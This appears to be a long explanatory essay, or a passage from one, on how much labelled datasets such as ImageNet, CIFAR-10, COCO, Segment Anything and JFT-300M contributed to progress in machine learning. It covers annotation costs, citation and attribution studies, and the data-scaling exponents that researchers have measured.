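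The ages also depend heavily on what counts as the key algorithm. Wissner-Gross dates GoogLeNet's key algorithm to the first convolutional networks of 1989, but GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with a new design that made the network deeper and wider with little extra computation. Dating it from that design would lower the average age of the algorithms to 14 years. The gap would still be large, but the other five cases involve similar choices, since he describes most of the algorithms as variants of older ones.

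Wissner-Gross also leaves out computing power, which arrived at about the same times as the datasets. In 2006 Nvidia released the software that let its graphics chips do general calculation. Hinton's group used it to train a speech network in 2009, the year Li's team published ImageNet. If the last ingredient to arrive is the one that mattered, the case for the chips is about as strong as the case for the labels. The case for chips is even clearer with Deep Blue, which ran on chips built specially for chess.

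Some of the datasets could hardly have existed much sooner. Before web search and Mechanical Turk, ImageNet would have been hugely expensive to make, and Google could not have gathered more than a trillion words of text without the web.

Only ImageNet depended on paid annotators to label what each example showed. The chess games were records of real play, and Watson's documents were mostly reference works and books that people had written for other readers. The Atari collection is software that runs the games, not really a dataset, and the program learned from the scores it achieved. The other three cases may show that AI needs suitable material to learn from, but they provide little evidence about hand-made labels.

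Wissner-Gross also made a forecast, which is a better test of his claim than cases chosen in hindsight. He thought that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised exams within a few years. Language models now do both, so he was right that the tasks were within reach. But data was probably not all that was missing, because these models are built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, after his essay appeared, and they run on far more powerful hardware.

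### CIFAR-10 and the evidence from citations

Souza and colleagues studied the question using interviews, a survey and a large set of citations. They focused mainly on CIFAR-10, a dataset named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which ran the 2008 summer school where students labelled it.

According to Rob Fergus, one of the makers of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, Hinton chose the categories and sat the students down at computers. Fergus and Krizhevsky had written a program that showed the students candidate pictures from the larger collection, and the students removed the mistakes. This was essentially ImageNet's method on a tiny scale. At ten seconds each, 60,000 pictures would take 167 hours to check once, or about a working day for 20 people, though the students must also have looked at many pictures that they rejected.

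CIFAR-10 was useful partly because it was small. Its pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers could test new networks quickly on modest hardware. It was about the same size as MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and also had ten categories, so they could adapt their existing networks. Yoshua Bengio said that researchers working on CIFAR-10 found tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Fergus said, "The AlexNet paper, I'm not sure would have happened" without CIFAR-10. If he is right, a few days of student labour contributed to the breakthrough, along with ImageNet's millions of labels.

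These are the memories of people close to the events. Five of the seven interviewees had links to the institute, which also helped to fund the study, and none of CIFAR-10's three creators took part. The survey has a similar weakness, because all 295 researchers who replied had written papers that mentioned the CIFAR datasets, and fewer than one in ten recipients completed it. Of those who replied, 76% called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for deep learning. Their practical answers are more informative. About 90% said that availability and ease of comparison with other work were important reasons for choosing CIFAR-10, and 65% had first encountered it as students.

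For the statistical part, Souza and colleagues collected 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that mentioned a labelled dataset in their title, abstract or keywords. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to compare how often patents and other papers cited them:

expected citations = exp(β₁ × CIFAR-10 only + β₂ × CIFAR-10 with others + β₃ × ImageNet + controls)

Each dataset term is 1 if the paper mentioned that dataset and 0 if not. The controls include the year, the field, the number of authors and the share of authors who worked for companies. A coefficient β multiplies expected citations by e^β, so the coefficient of 1.090 for early patents means 2.97 times as many expected citations.

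| Citations compared with papers using other datasets | CIFAR-10 only | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From patents, papers of 2010–2014 | +197% | +161% |
| From patents, papers of 2015–2022 | +47% (weak evidence) | +7% (could be chance) |
| From other papers, papers of 2010–2014 | +102% | +81% |
| From other papers, papers of 2015–2022 | +9% (could be chance) | +47% |

In the early years, papers using either dataset received far more citations from both patents and scientific papers. Later, papers using CIFAR-10 kept some of their lead only in patents, and those using ImageNet only in science. Souza and colleagues attribute this to cost and difficulty. By 2014 programs made fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 than people did, so it no longer challenged scientists, but it was still cheap and familiar for engineers testing a product. ImageNet was still hard enough for scientists to tell which new ideas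 worked.

That explanation is plausible, but the increase in patent citations is small in absolute terms. The average later paper received 0.14 patent citations, so a 47% increase is roughly one extra patent citation for every 16 papers.

The figures also cannot show that either dataset caused a breakthrough. Researchers choose their datasets, and good laboratories may have been quicker to adopt CIFAR-10 and would have written influential papers anyway. Papers that use a popular benchmark also attract citations because later authors need earlier results to compare with their own. The regression compares papers that used CIFAR-10 with papers that used something else, but to judge whether deep learning depended on CIFAR-10, one would need to know what Krizhevsky would have done if it had not existed.

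A more basic limitation is that Souza and colleagues removed the 23 most-cited papers from the sample as breakthroughs too unlike ordinary papers. One of these, the paper that introduced the very deep network ResNet, has more than 95,000 citations. Removing them makes the averages more reliable, but the regression then describes ordinary papers and leaves out the breakthroughs that the claim about datasets is meant to explain. Souza and colleagues call the study mainly descriptive and suggest that later work look for sudden outside changes in the datasets available.

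### How much of the progress came from data

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate the contributions of computing power, data and algorithms to progress on ImageNet. They collected results from 124 models and fitted an equation in which accuracy is the product of two terms, both between 0 and 1. One term rises with computing power and the other with the number of training images, and better algorithms can raise both over time. Because the terms are multiplied, a shortage of data limits accuracy however much computing power a model has.

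This makes it hard to say how much each input contributed. Suppose a model is 40% accurate. A better algorithm alone would raise that to 50%, more data alone to 45%, and both together to 65%. If the algorithm is added first, it gets credit for 10 points and the data for 15. If the data is added first, it gets credit for 5 points and the algorithm for 20. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every possible order. Here that would give the algorithm 15 points and the data 10.

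| Improvement | Algorithms | Computing power | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

BiT-L and ViT-e were trained on much larger datasets than the one used in the competition, and data accounts for 12% to 28% of the improvement in models of this kind. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement to computing power, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

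These figures suggest that data did not set the pace of image recognition after 2012. They provide much less evidence about the years before. The comparison starts with AlexNet, and every model in the sample was tested on ImageNet, so the method can't measure how much the field gained from having ImageNet in the first place.

The estimates are also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu had to use prior assumptions to get sensible values for the effect of data. They found that algorithms mostly helped models use computing power better, halving the amount needed about every nine months (with a plausible range of four to 25 months). They found no clear sign that newer algorithms needed fewer labels, though the error range is wide enough to include large savings.

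Their measure of algorithmic progress counts any improvement over time that didn't come from more images or computing power, and that could include better data. Beren, a blogger with experience in the field, argues that accounts of language models often mistake better data for better algorithms. He compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. He considers their design and training methods practically identical, and credits Qwen3's far better performance to larger datasets that are much closer to the tasks on which people test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of exercises in mathematics and programming.

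Beren's argument is persuasive, but he offers no measurements to support it. He proposes a simple experiment in which an old and a new design are each trained on old and new data, with the same computing power each time, and says he would bet on the data making the bigger difference. Someone who reposted his essay cited *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in support, but admitted misreading it after one of its authors replied. That paper measures how well models predict text, which the author pointed out is not the same as how well they do on useful tasks. Training on better exercises could greatly improve a model's exam results while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

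Beren's objection is weaker for the ImageNet contest. ResNet50 was trained on the same labelled competition images as AlexNet, so hidden improvements in the data can't explain why it did better. In this one case, the improvement clearly came from algorithms and computing power.

### Why few people make datasets

Li had trouble paying for ImageNet, even though open datasets are useful. An open dataset is a public good, like street lighting. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody is shut out of using it. A thousand laboratories can train on ImageNet at once, and the labels do not wear out. But the maker bears the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit, so people tend to make too few public goods unless a government or a charity pays.

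About 5,650 of the papers that Souza and colleagues collected, or around a fifth, mention ImageNet. If its labels cost between $90,000 and $2.5 million in wages, that is between $16 and $440 per paper, not counting projects that used ImageNet without naming it so prominently. Almost any laboratory could have afforded its share, but very few could have paid the whole cost for the benefit of the rest.

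Wissner-Gross calls the result a "tragedy of the research commons", in which attention, money and promotions have gone more to new algorithms than to new datasets. He means that too few people contribute to a shared resource, whereas "tragedy of the commons" usually refers to people overusing one. The events of 2012 fit his description. Li's laboratory had spent two years close to running out of money, and at the 2009 conference her team got a poster rather than a lecture. Within months of AlexNet's victory, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

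Li did become famous for ImageNet, so credit can come eventually, but a young researcher who needs a job within a few years can't count on that. No one seems to have measured the gap in rewards well. Souza and colleagues excluded papers that introduce datasets, so their citation figures measure what people gained from using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, not from making them.

CIFAR-10 avoided the problem because it was cheap to make. The institute paid for little more than meetings and summer schools, the students were already there, and Hinton's group needed the labels for its own research. Souza and colleagues doubt that this model still works now that a few large companies spend heavily on data and computing power and share less of what they make. They call for substantial public investment in university research to keep some research open.

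## The cost of outlining objects in COCO and Segment Anything

COCO, released in 2014, and Segment Anything, released in 2023, are two well-known collections of outlined objects. Microsoft paid the crowdworkers who made COCO, and Meta made Segment Anything. An ImageNet label only names something in the photograph. A program that has to count the dogs in a picture, or steer around one, also needs examples of where dogs are. Annotators can mark a dog's location with a tight box or with an outline, also called a mask, which separates the dog's pixels from everything else.

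The table below compares how long different kinds of label take. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports hours of work, from which one can calculate the time per label. Meta (2023) gives times for boxes and for outlines drawn with a model's help.

| One annotator's task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Decide whether one kind of object is present (COCO) | 0.3 |
| Put a cross on one object (COCO) | about 2 |
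| Draw a box with the fastest tools | 7 |
| Outline an object with a model's help | 14 |
| Outline an object by hand (COCO) | 79 |

The first figure is low because COCO's workers could rule out many kinds of object at a glance. They did the first two tasks eight times per photograph but drew each outline only once, so the gap in total cost is smaller than the gap between the figures in the table.

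### COCO's three stages

COCO covers 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old could recognise. To help choose them, the researchers asked children aged four to eight to name everything they saw around them. Its 328,000 photographs came mostly from searches for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame. Each photograph contains 7.7 labelled objects on average.

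In the first stage, workers on Mechanical Turk recorded which kinds of object each photograph contained. Asking 91 questions about each photograph would have cost too much, so the researchers sorted the objects into 11 groups. A worker who saw no animals skipped that group, and one who saw a dog dragged a dog icon onto it. Eight workers looked at each photograph, and one yes was enough to record an object, whereas ImageNet required more agreement. A false yes could be corrected later, but nobody would go back for an object that all eight had missed. If each worker has an even chance of noticing an object, all eight will miss it only 0.4% of the time. Eight crowdworkers combined found more than any one of seven experts, who were the paper's authors. This stage took about 20,000 hours.

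In the second stage, eight workers per photograph marked every object with a cross, up to ten of each kind, which took another 10,000 hours.

In the third stage, workers outlined the objects. They first had to pass a test for each kind of object, and only about one in three did. One worker drew each outline, and three to five others judged it. The judges saw 64 outlines at a time, including four known to be bad, and had to catch at least three of the four for their work to count. Rejected outlines went back to be redrawn. Drawing took over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or 55,000 hours for 2.5 million.

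The three stages add up to 85,000 hours, excluding the judging. Lin and colleagues give a total of "over 70,000", which may date from before they raised the number of workers in the first two stages to eight. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 42 years to do 85,000 hours of work. Lin and colleagues don't say what wage they paid. At $7 an hour, which a typical Mechanical Turk worker earned in 2019, the work would cost $595,000, or 24 cents per object. At the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends, it would cost about $1 million.

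ImageNet probably took about as much labour as COCO, an estimated 91,000 hours assuming half a second per judgement, but it has 43 times as many pictures. This works out to an average of 23 seconds per picture for ImageNet and more than 15 minutes for COCO.

Lin and colleagues also trained a deformable parts model, a leading method from before deep learning, on part of COCO and compared it with a version trained on PASCAL VOC. The COCO version scored higher on COCO's photographs (19.1 against 16.9) but lower on PASCAL VOC's (26.8 against 29.6). They suspected that the model was too simple to learn from cluttered scenes. The test is small, but it is evidence against the strong claim that a better dataset is enough to make an old algorithm succeed.

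### Fewer questions and cheaper boxes

The ImageNet team faced a similar workload when it added object detection to its competition in 2013. Annotators had to find every object of 200 kinds in 60,000 validation and test images. That meant 12 million yes-or-no answers, 80 times as many as the main contest needed to check one object in each of its 150,000 images.

Russakovsky and colleagues reduced the number of questions per image by arranging them in a tree. If a worker answered no to "is there an animal in the image?", the system filled in a no for every kind of animal. A mistaken no therefore ruled out everything below it in the tree, while a mistaken yes only added a few questions. Suppose the 200 kinds of object fell into ten groups of 20. A photograph containing only a cat would then need 30 answers instead of 200. The team built the tree by hand over several attempts, preferring broad,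 clear questions, such as whether there was a mammal, to narrow ones, such as whether there was an animal that could climb trees.

Checking a box is much quicker than drawing one, so instead of paying several people to draw the same box and comparing the results, the team had one worker draw a single box, a second check that it was tight, and a third check whether any object still lacked one. The team used pictures with known answers to catch careless checkers. In a sample of 2,000 images, 99.2% of the boxes were tight and 97.9% of the images had no box missing. Even with these savings, the team drew boxes on only about 40% of the main contest's training images.

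*Scaling Up Object Detection* (Russakovsky, 2015) describes a method that learned to locate objects without boxes, using only yes-or-no labels, with a small loss of accuracy.

### How Segment Anything drew a billion outlines

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) sped up annotation with a model called SAM, which they first trained on existing public datasets of outlines. When a professional annotator clicked on an object, SAM proposed an outline almost instantly. The annotator could correct it by clicking on points inside or outside the object, or by repairing the edge with a digital brush and eraser. The researchers then retrained SAM on the finished outlines to improve it, and repeated the cycle.

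| Stage | Who drew the outlines | Number of outlines | Human seconds per outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators, with SAM's help | 4.3 million | 34, falling to 14 |
| 2 | Annotators, after SAM had outlined the easier objects | 5.9 million | 34 |
| 3 | SAM alone | 1.1 billion | 0 |

The time went back up in the second stage because the objects left for people were harder. The 14-second figure is also low partly because the instructions encouraged annotators to move to the next image once an outline took more than 30 seconds. COCO's workers had no such instruction, so SAM's help accounts for only part of the difference between 79 seconds and 14.

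In the third stage, the researchers placed a grid of 1,024 points over each image. A point on a shirt could mark the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM produced several outlines for each point. Software kept the outlines that SAM predicted were accurate and that barely changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly, then removed duplicates. This left about 100 outlines per image across 11 million images.

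At the reported speeds, the first two stages would have taken 72,000 to 96,000 hours, about as much human work as COCO, but with the model's help that work led to about 440 times as many outlines. Drawing all 1.1 billion by hand at COCO's speed would take 24 million hours. Even with SAM's help throughout, annotators would have needed a prohibitive amount of time. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) puts the time at more than 30 minutes per image, although 100 outlines at 14 seconds each take 23 minutes.

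Unlike COCO's outlines, Segment Anything's are not labelled with the names of the objects. Annotators outlined anything they could describe, but the researchers did not collect the descriptions. A program trained on these outlines can learn where a dog ends and the grass begins without learning that the animal is a dog.

To check the automatic outlines, Mintun and colleagues asked professional annotators to correct all of the outlines in 500 images, about 50,000 in total. They measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. For 94% of the outlines, SAM's version and the corrected one overlapped by more than 90%. In earlier studies, different people's outlines of the same object overlapped by 85–91%. But the professionals started from SAM's outlines and may have left passable ones alone, so their agreement with SAM is probably higher than if they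 had started from scratch.

Two other results give better support. A version of SAM trained only on automatic outlines scored about half a point lower than one trained on the output of all three stages. People also rated SAM's outlines above those of a model trained on LVIS, a dataset outlined by hand, although that model matched LVIS's outlines more closely. Mintun and colleagues suspect that it had learned the annotators' quirks. For example, LVIS outlines can't contain holes, so the gap inside a mug's handle counts as part of the mug.

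Most of the billion outlines were unnecessary for training SAM. Using a tenth of the images, with about 100 million outlines, gave results comparable to using the full set, but using a hundredth of the images gave much worse results.

### AI annotators and checkers in SAM 3

Meta extended the method to video in *SAM 2* (2024), whose dataset combines manual and automatic outlines in 196 hours of footage. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) brought back object names, with a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object. Training it required pictures paired with phrases, many of them for things that were not in the picture.

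AI models do most of the labelling. One model proposes phrases, some chosen to cause errors in the current version of SAM 3, and SAM 3 draws the outlines. A second model accepts or rejects each outline, and another checks whether any object matching the phrase is still missing. If so, a person corrects the result. People did all the checking at first, and the researchers used those decisions to train a language model, Llama 3.2, to take over.

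Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same pictures of food and drink. They had not trained SAM 3 or the checkers on this subject. The times are averages per picture-phrase pair, and a picture may contain several objects that match the phrase.

| Method | Seconds, all pairs | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People start from nothing | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| People start from SAM 3's outlines | 86 | 205 | 70 |
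| People check, then correct | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| AI checks, then people correct | 23 | 152 | 6 |

SAM 3's outlines saved only four seconds by themselves. Splitting the job into checking and correcting saved 36, and having AI do the checks saved another 27. About 86% of the total saving came from pairs in which the phrase matched nothing (last column). These made up 88.5% of all pairs, and people working from scratch spent over a minute confirming that a particular food was absent. When the object was present, human time fell by only about a third.

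The AI checkers are about as accurate as people, at least when measured against the majority view of several annotators. When judging outlines, the AI checker agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for a single person. When spotting missing objects, it agreed 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single person. This test can't detect mistakes that most annotators share, and the AI checkers learned from the same kind of human decisions. On unfamiliar subjects, the checker for missing objects did worse than people until it had learned from a few thousand new examples labelled by people.

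The finished dataset has 52 million outlines made with some human involvement and another 1.4 billion made with none. The smaller set improved the score more in a test with a lighter version of the model. Training on existing public datasets gave a score of 23.7 out of 100. Adding part of the fully automatic set raised it to 32.8, and adding the set with human involvement as well raised it to 47.4.

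In one of Carion's experiments, a model trained on automatic food labels eventually outperformed the system that had made them. Fei-Fei Li's team had feared that such labels would hold back later models, and this result suggests that they do not always do so. But the model was also trained on human-checked labels for other subjects, and the automatic labels were less useful without them.

People still correct the models' mistakes by redrawing poor outlines, adding missing objects and rejecting phrases that can't be outlined, such as "it" or "blue". They also have to decide what a phrase covers, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. Voxel51's *What SAM 3 Means for Data Annotation* argues that the main work is shifting from drawing outlines to choosing what to label and reviewing the results. Voxel51 sells software for that work, but the timings also support its claim.

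Starting from a model's suggestions does not always save time. In a test on video, people who labelled a clip from scratch took an average of 38 minutes per phrase. Those who checked and corrected a model's outlines took 54 minutes but found 9% more objects.

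## The JFT-300M experiment and the returns to more labels

By 2017 researchers were training image networks with 101 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, on much faster chips. Most of them still used the same 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet competition. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) found this odd and asked what would happen if the data grew too. They thought it hadn't grown mainly because nobody had built a larger collection with human-checked labels. The full ImageNet, with 14 million images, was an exception, but the competition set had become the standard for pretraining. Google, where the researchers worked, had a private collection 250 times as large as the competition set.

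### How Google labelled 300 million images

JFT-300M has 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 categories, including 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle. It comes from the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm, not human annotators, made the labels. It started with more than a billion pairs of an image and a possible label, then used web signals, links between pages and users' behaviour to pick the pairs most likely to be right.

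About 20% of the labels in JFT-300M are wrong. Some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for example, are labelled "tortoise". Many more labels are missing. The dataset has an average of 1.26 labels per image, while a set of 14,000 images that the researchers used to monitor training has about 37. The training program could fill in broader categories, so that a picture of an apple also counted as fruit, but it treated every other missing label as a "no". The categories are also very uneven, with more than 2 million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

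### What the extra images bought

Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on JFT-300M for two months on 50 graphics cards, then fine-tuned it for other tasks. They compared it with the same network trained only on ImageNet before fine-tuning.

| Task (score out of 100) | ImageNet only | JFT-300M only | ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in COCO | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
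| Finding objects in PASCAL VOC | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects in PASCAL VOC | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating body joints in COCO | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. About 11% of ImageNet's validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but removing them hardly changed the scores, so this overlap can't explain the gains.

The researchers also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. On COCO, the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of images roughly tripled, which they described as logarithmic growth. The extra images mattered more than the extra categories. With 30 million images, using all 18,000 categories instead of about 1,000 added only 0.7 points. Switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M also helped larger networks more, adding 3 points on COCO for a network with 152 layers but less than 2 for one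 with 50.

The comparison confounds the amount of data with the length of training. Each network went through its subset four times, so the one with 300 million images trained ten times as long as the one with 30 million. On the full set, extending training from 1.3 passes to four raised the score from 35.0 to 36.8. Some of the apparent gain from more data therefore came from more computation.

The subsets also allow a rough estimate of how many carelessly labelled images are needed to match one carefully labelled image. With 30 million JFT images the network scored 31.9, less than the 34.5 it reached on the same test after training on ImageNet's 1.2 million. If its score rose logarithmically with the number of images, it would have needed about 100 million JFT images to catch up, or more than 80 for each ImageNet image. The comparison favours ImageNet, because the network trained on it made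 150 passes through the data. Labels that cost almost nothing can still be worth using even if 80 times as many are needed.

A network can learn from labels that are 20% wrong because scattered mistakes don't form a pattern. If a fifth of the "tortoise" pictures show unrelated things, most of them still have tortoises in common. A mistake that recurs, like the glasses, does more harm. Sun and colleagues concluded that the scale of the data could outweigh the noise in the labels, but they had no corrected version of JFT-300M to train on, so they couldn't measure how much the noise hurt performance.

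### Why ImageNet accuracy rose by less than two points

The rise in accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2% means the error fell from 22.5% to 20.8%, which is very little for 250 times as many images. On the learning curve that Hestness and colleagues measured for ImageNet, which has an exponent of −0.309, 250 times as many labelled ImageNet photographs would have cut the error to about 4%. On the same curve, the improvement from JFT-300M would have taken only 29% more ImageNet photographs, or about 350,000.

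The most likely reason is that a learning curve shows the effect of adding examples of the same kind, labelled for the same task. JFT-300M has different categories, and the network was then trained on all of ImageNet's labels anyway, so pretraining gave it little more than a better starting point. The gain was larger, five points, for detecting objects in PASCAL VOC, which has only about 16,500 training images.

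The experiment probably also understated the benefit of training on JFT-300M. The researchers chose their training settings from experience with a million images, and for lack of time they stopped after four passes through the data instead of the full schedule of about ten. Errors in ImageNet's labels also limit the score. If about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, as Volkov's audit found, even a network that always named the right object would score well below 100%.

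These results count against the strong claim that datasets determine the pace of progress. With five guesses per image, AlexNet's error was 16.4%. The 101-layer network cut it to 6.1% with the same training labels, though on a slightly different test, and JFT-300M then cut it to 5.3%. Better networks and faster chips had reduced the error far more than the extra images did. On COCO, however, the improvement from JFT-300M was larger than what another leading network had gained from doubling its number of layers.

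An earlier study by Armand Joulin and colleagues had found no benefit from going to 100 million images. They had trained networks on photographs from Flickr, and the networks' scores for detecting objects levelled off. Sun and colleagues suggest that Flickr's less varied pictures and noisier labels may have contributed, but they give more weight to the use of early network designs, AlexNet and one other.

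Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, give this explanation a mathematical form. They trained networks of many sizes on fractions of ImageNet and other datasets, and found that error is roughly a sum of three parts:

error ≈ part due to limited data + part due to limited network size + floor

One part of the error shrinks as a power law as the data grows, and a second part does the same as the network grows. Suppose these parts are 6 and 10 points and a third is 4, for a total error of 20%. If ten times the data halves the first part, the error falls to 17%, and another tenfold increase brings it to 15.5%. More data alone cannot bring it below 14%. A researcher who kept the network fixed would see the error level off and might attribute this to the data rather than to the size of the network.

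### Learning curves in four fields

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained leading models for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech transcription on random subsets of data, roughly doubling the number of examples each time. For each subset, they searched for the network size that did best on a fixed set of held-out examples, so that too small a network would not limit the gains from more data. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-card time.

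| Task | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images, five guesses | −0.488 | 67% |
| Recognising images, one guess | −0.309 | 51% |
| Transcribing speech | −0.299 | 50% |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting text letter by letter | −0.094 | 19% |
| Predicting text word by word | −0.066 | 14% |

Most earlier theories had predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, so extra data reduces error on real tasks much less than theorists expected. The two image rows come from the same experiments with different scoring rules, so part of the difference between tasks may come from how researchers measure error.

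The finding that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper comes from comparing designs on the same task. For predicting words, two versions of one design and a third, quite different network had nearly identical exponents, and the exponents of two speech designs were also close. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets, because the ranking should hold on large ones. But they tested no transformers, and later researchers found that some innovations in language models help more as computing power grows.

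*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found a similar pattern in tabular data, such as weather records and delivery times. Across nine methods and eight datasets, a single exponent per dataset fitted almost as well as a separate one for each method. On seven of the eight datasets, using the single exponent reduced the variation explained by less than one percentage point. The curves were fitted to existing results, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

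An exponent measured on one collection of images may not apply to another. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports an exponent of only −0.03 for satellite images, measured between 5,000 and 1 million images after the researchers left out failed training runs. This exponent describes a different kind of error from the one in the table, but anyone who had used ImageNet's exponent to budget for satellite images would have expected far too much improvement from adding more. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the power-law form may be partly an artefact of how researchers fit the curves.

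### Logarithm or power law?

Hestness and colleagues called it curious that the JFT-300M experiment found logarithmic growth, since they had found power laws. With every tenfold increase in data, logarithmic growth adds the same number of points, while a power law removes the same percentage of the remaining error. The two curves can look almost identical. The table shows both fitted to the COCO scores for 30 million and 300 million images, with the error taken as the gap to a perfect 100.

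| Images | Logarithmic growth | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (measured) | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 300 million (measured) | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| 30 billion | 46.6 | 45.6 |
| 300 billion | 51.5 | 49.5 |

At 3 billion images the predictions differ by less than half a point, so the experiment could not have distinguished them. In *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) note that a study of 3.5 billion Instagram images also found logarithmic growth. The team worked for Scale AI, which sells data labelling.

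The choice of formula matters more when the curve is steep. With ImageNet's exponent, an error of 20% falls to 9.8% with ten times the data and 4.8% with a hundred times. A logarithmic curve with the same first drop would put the error below zero at a hundred times the data, which is impossible. Neither formula is reliably better for budgeting. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) describes a comparison of several curve shapes in which each tended to overestimate or underestimate the data needed, and none was best everywhere.

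### The 2019 projection

For their 2019 projection of how much more data better models would need, Hestness and colleagues took accuracy targets from experts and earlier studies.

| Task | Error at the time | Target | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text by letter | 1.30 bits per letter | 0.70 | 971 times as much |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times |
| Predicting text by word | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times |
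| Recognising images | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times |
| Transcribing speech | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times |

(Bits and nats are units for how badly a model predicts the next letter or word.)

For images, the error had to fall by a factor of 3.88 (19.4 ÷ 5). With an exponent of −0.309, that takes about 81 times as much data (3.88^(1/0.309)), or 103 million images instead of 1.3 million. At ImageNet's estimated wages of 0.6 to 18 cents per accepted image, the labels would cost between $650,000 and $18 million, which a large company could easily afford. The same calculation for speech gives about 20 times as much data, not 33, so at least one of the published numbers for speech must be wrong.

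In 2017 Google already had nearly three times the projected 103 million images, and its network still got 20.8% wrong with one guess per image. Those images had noisier labels and categories that didn't match the benchmark's, so the result does not refute the projection, but it shows how much the kind of data added matters. The 5% target was also confused, because it seems to come from Russakovsky and colleagues' 5.1% estimate of human error, which allowed five guesses per image. The network trained on JFT-300M already had an error rate of 5.3% with five guesses. A 5% error rate with one guess would be lower than the share of validation labels that Volkov's team judged wrong, so a model could reach it only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

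Developers have far exceeded the 77 billion words of text projected as necessary to reach the target for word prediction. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put one heavily filtered collection of web pages at 3.8 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. At about three words to every four tokens, that is 37 times the projected amount. Nobody had to label any of it, because models learn to predict the next word, which is already on the page. Computing power had looked like the bigger obstacle in 2019, when Hestness and colleagues estimated that one pass through the data for the letter-by-letter target would take 9,600 years on a single chip.

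### Choosing better examples

If most new examples repeat what a network has already learned, choosing the unfamiliar ones might make the curve steeper. Hestness and colleagues suggested investigating this in 2017, after finding nothing else that changed the exponent. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which proposes a theory of where these exponents come from, still lists discarding redundant examples as future work.

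The best-known attempt to beat the power law is a 2022 study by Ben Sorscher and colleagues. Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj report that ranking examples and keeping only the most useful beat it in theory and in experiments, provided that the share discarded grew with the size of the dataset. On ImageNet, one ranking method let the researchers drop 20% of the images without losing accuracy. The method needed no labels for the images it ranked, so in principle a buyer could use it before paying annotators, but it relied on a network already trained on ImageNet.

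*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) proposes a way to reduce computing, but not annotation. Its mathematics and simulations suggest that one can replace a dataset with a far smaller weighted set, about 16 times the square root of the original number, and so double the exponent. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would shrink to about 17,500. With an exponent of −0.6 instead of −0.3, ten times as many examples would cut the error by 75% instead of 50%. But this counts only the examples left after compression, and someone still has to collect and label the full set first.

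Selecting examples can also make results worse. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analysed a simple classifier and found that keeping only hard examples beat using everything when data was plentiful and the labels were good, but using everything was best when data was scarce or the labels were poor. In their ImageNet experiments, a network labelled the images itself and then chose which to keep for further training. Keeping the easy images worked better when the network had first learned from 160,000 images, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it had first learned from 1.2 million. In the second case, the result was close to training on the human labels.

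Published results on competition mathematics also differ on whether more examples help. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen problems scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% when fine-tuned on the full set of 59,000 they were chosen from. On the hardest questions alone, models scored 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. These figures come from different projects, so factors other than the number of examples may have contributed.

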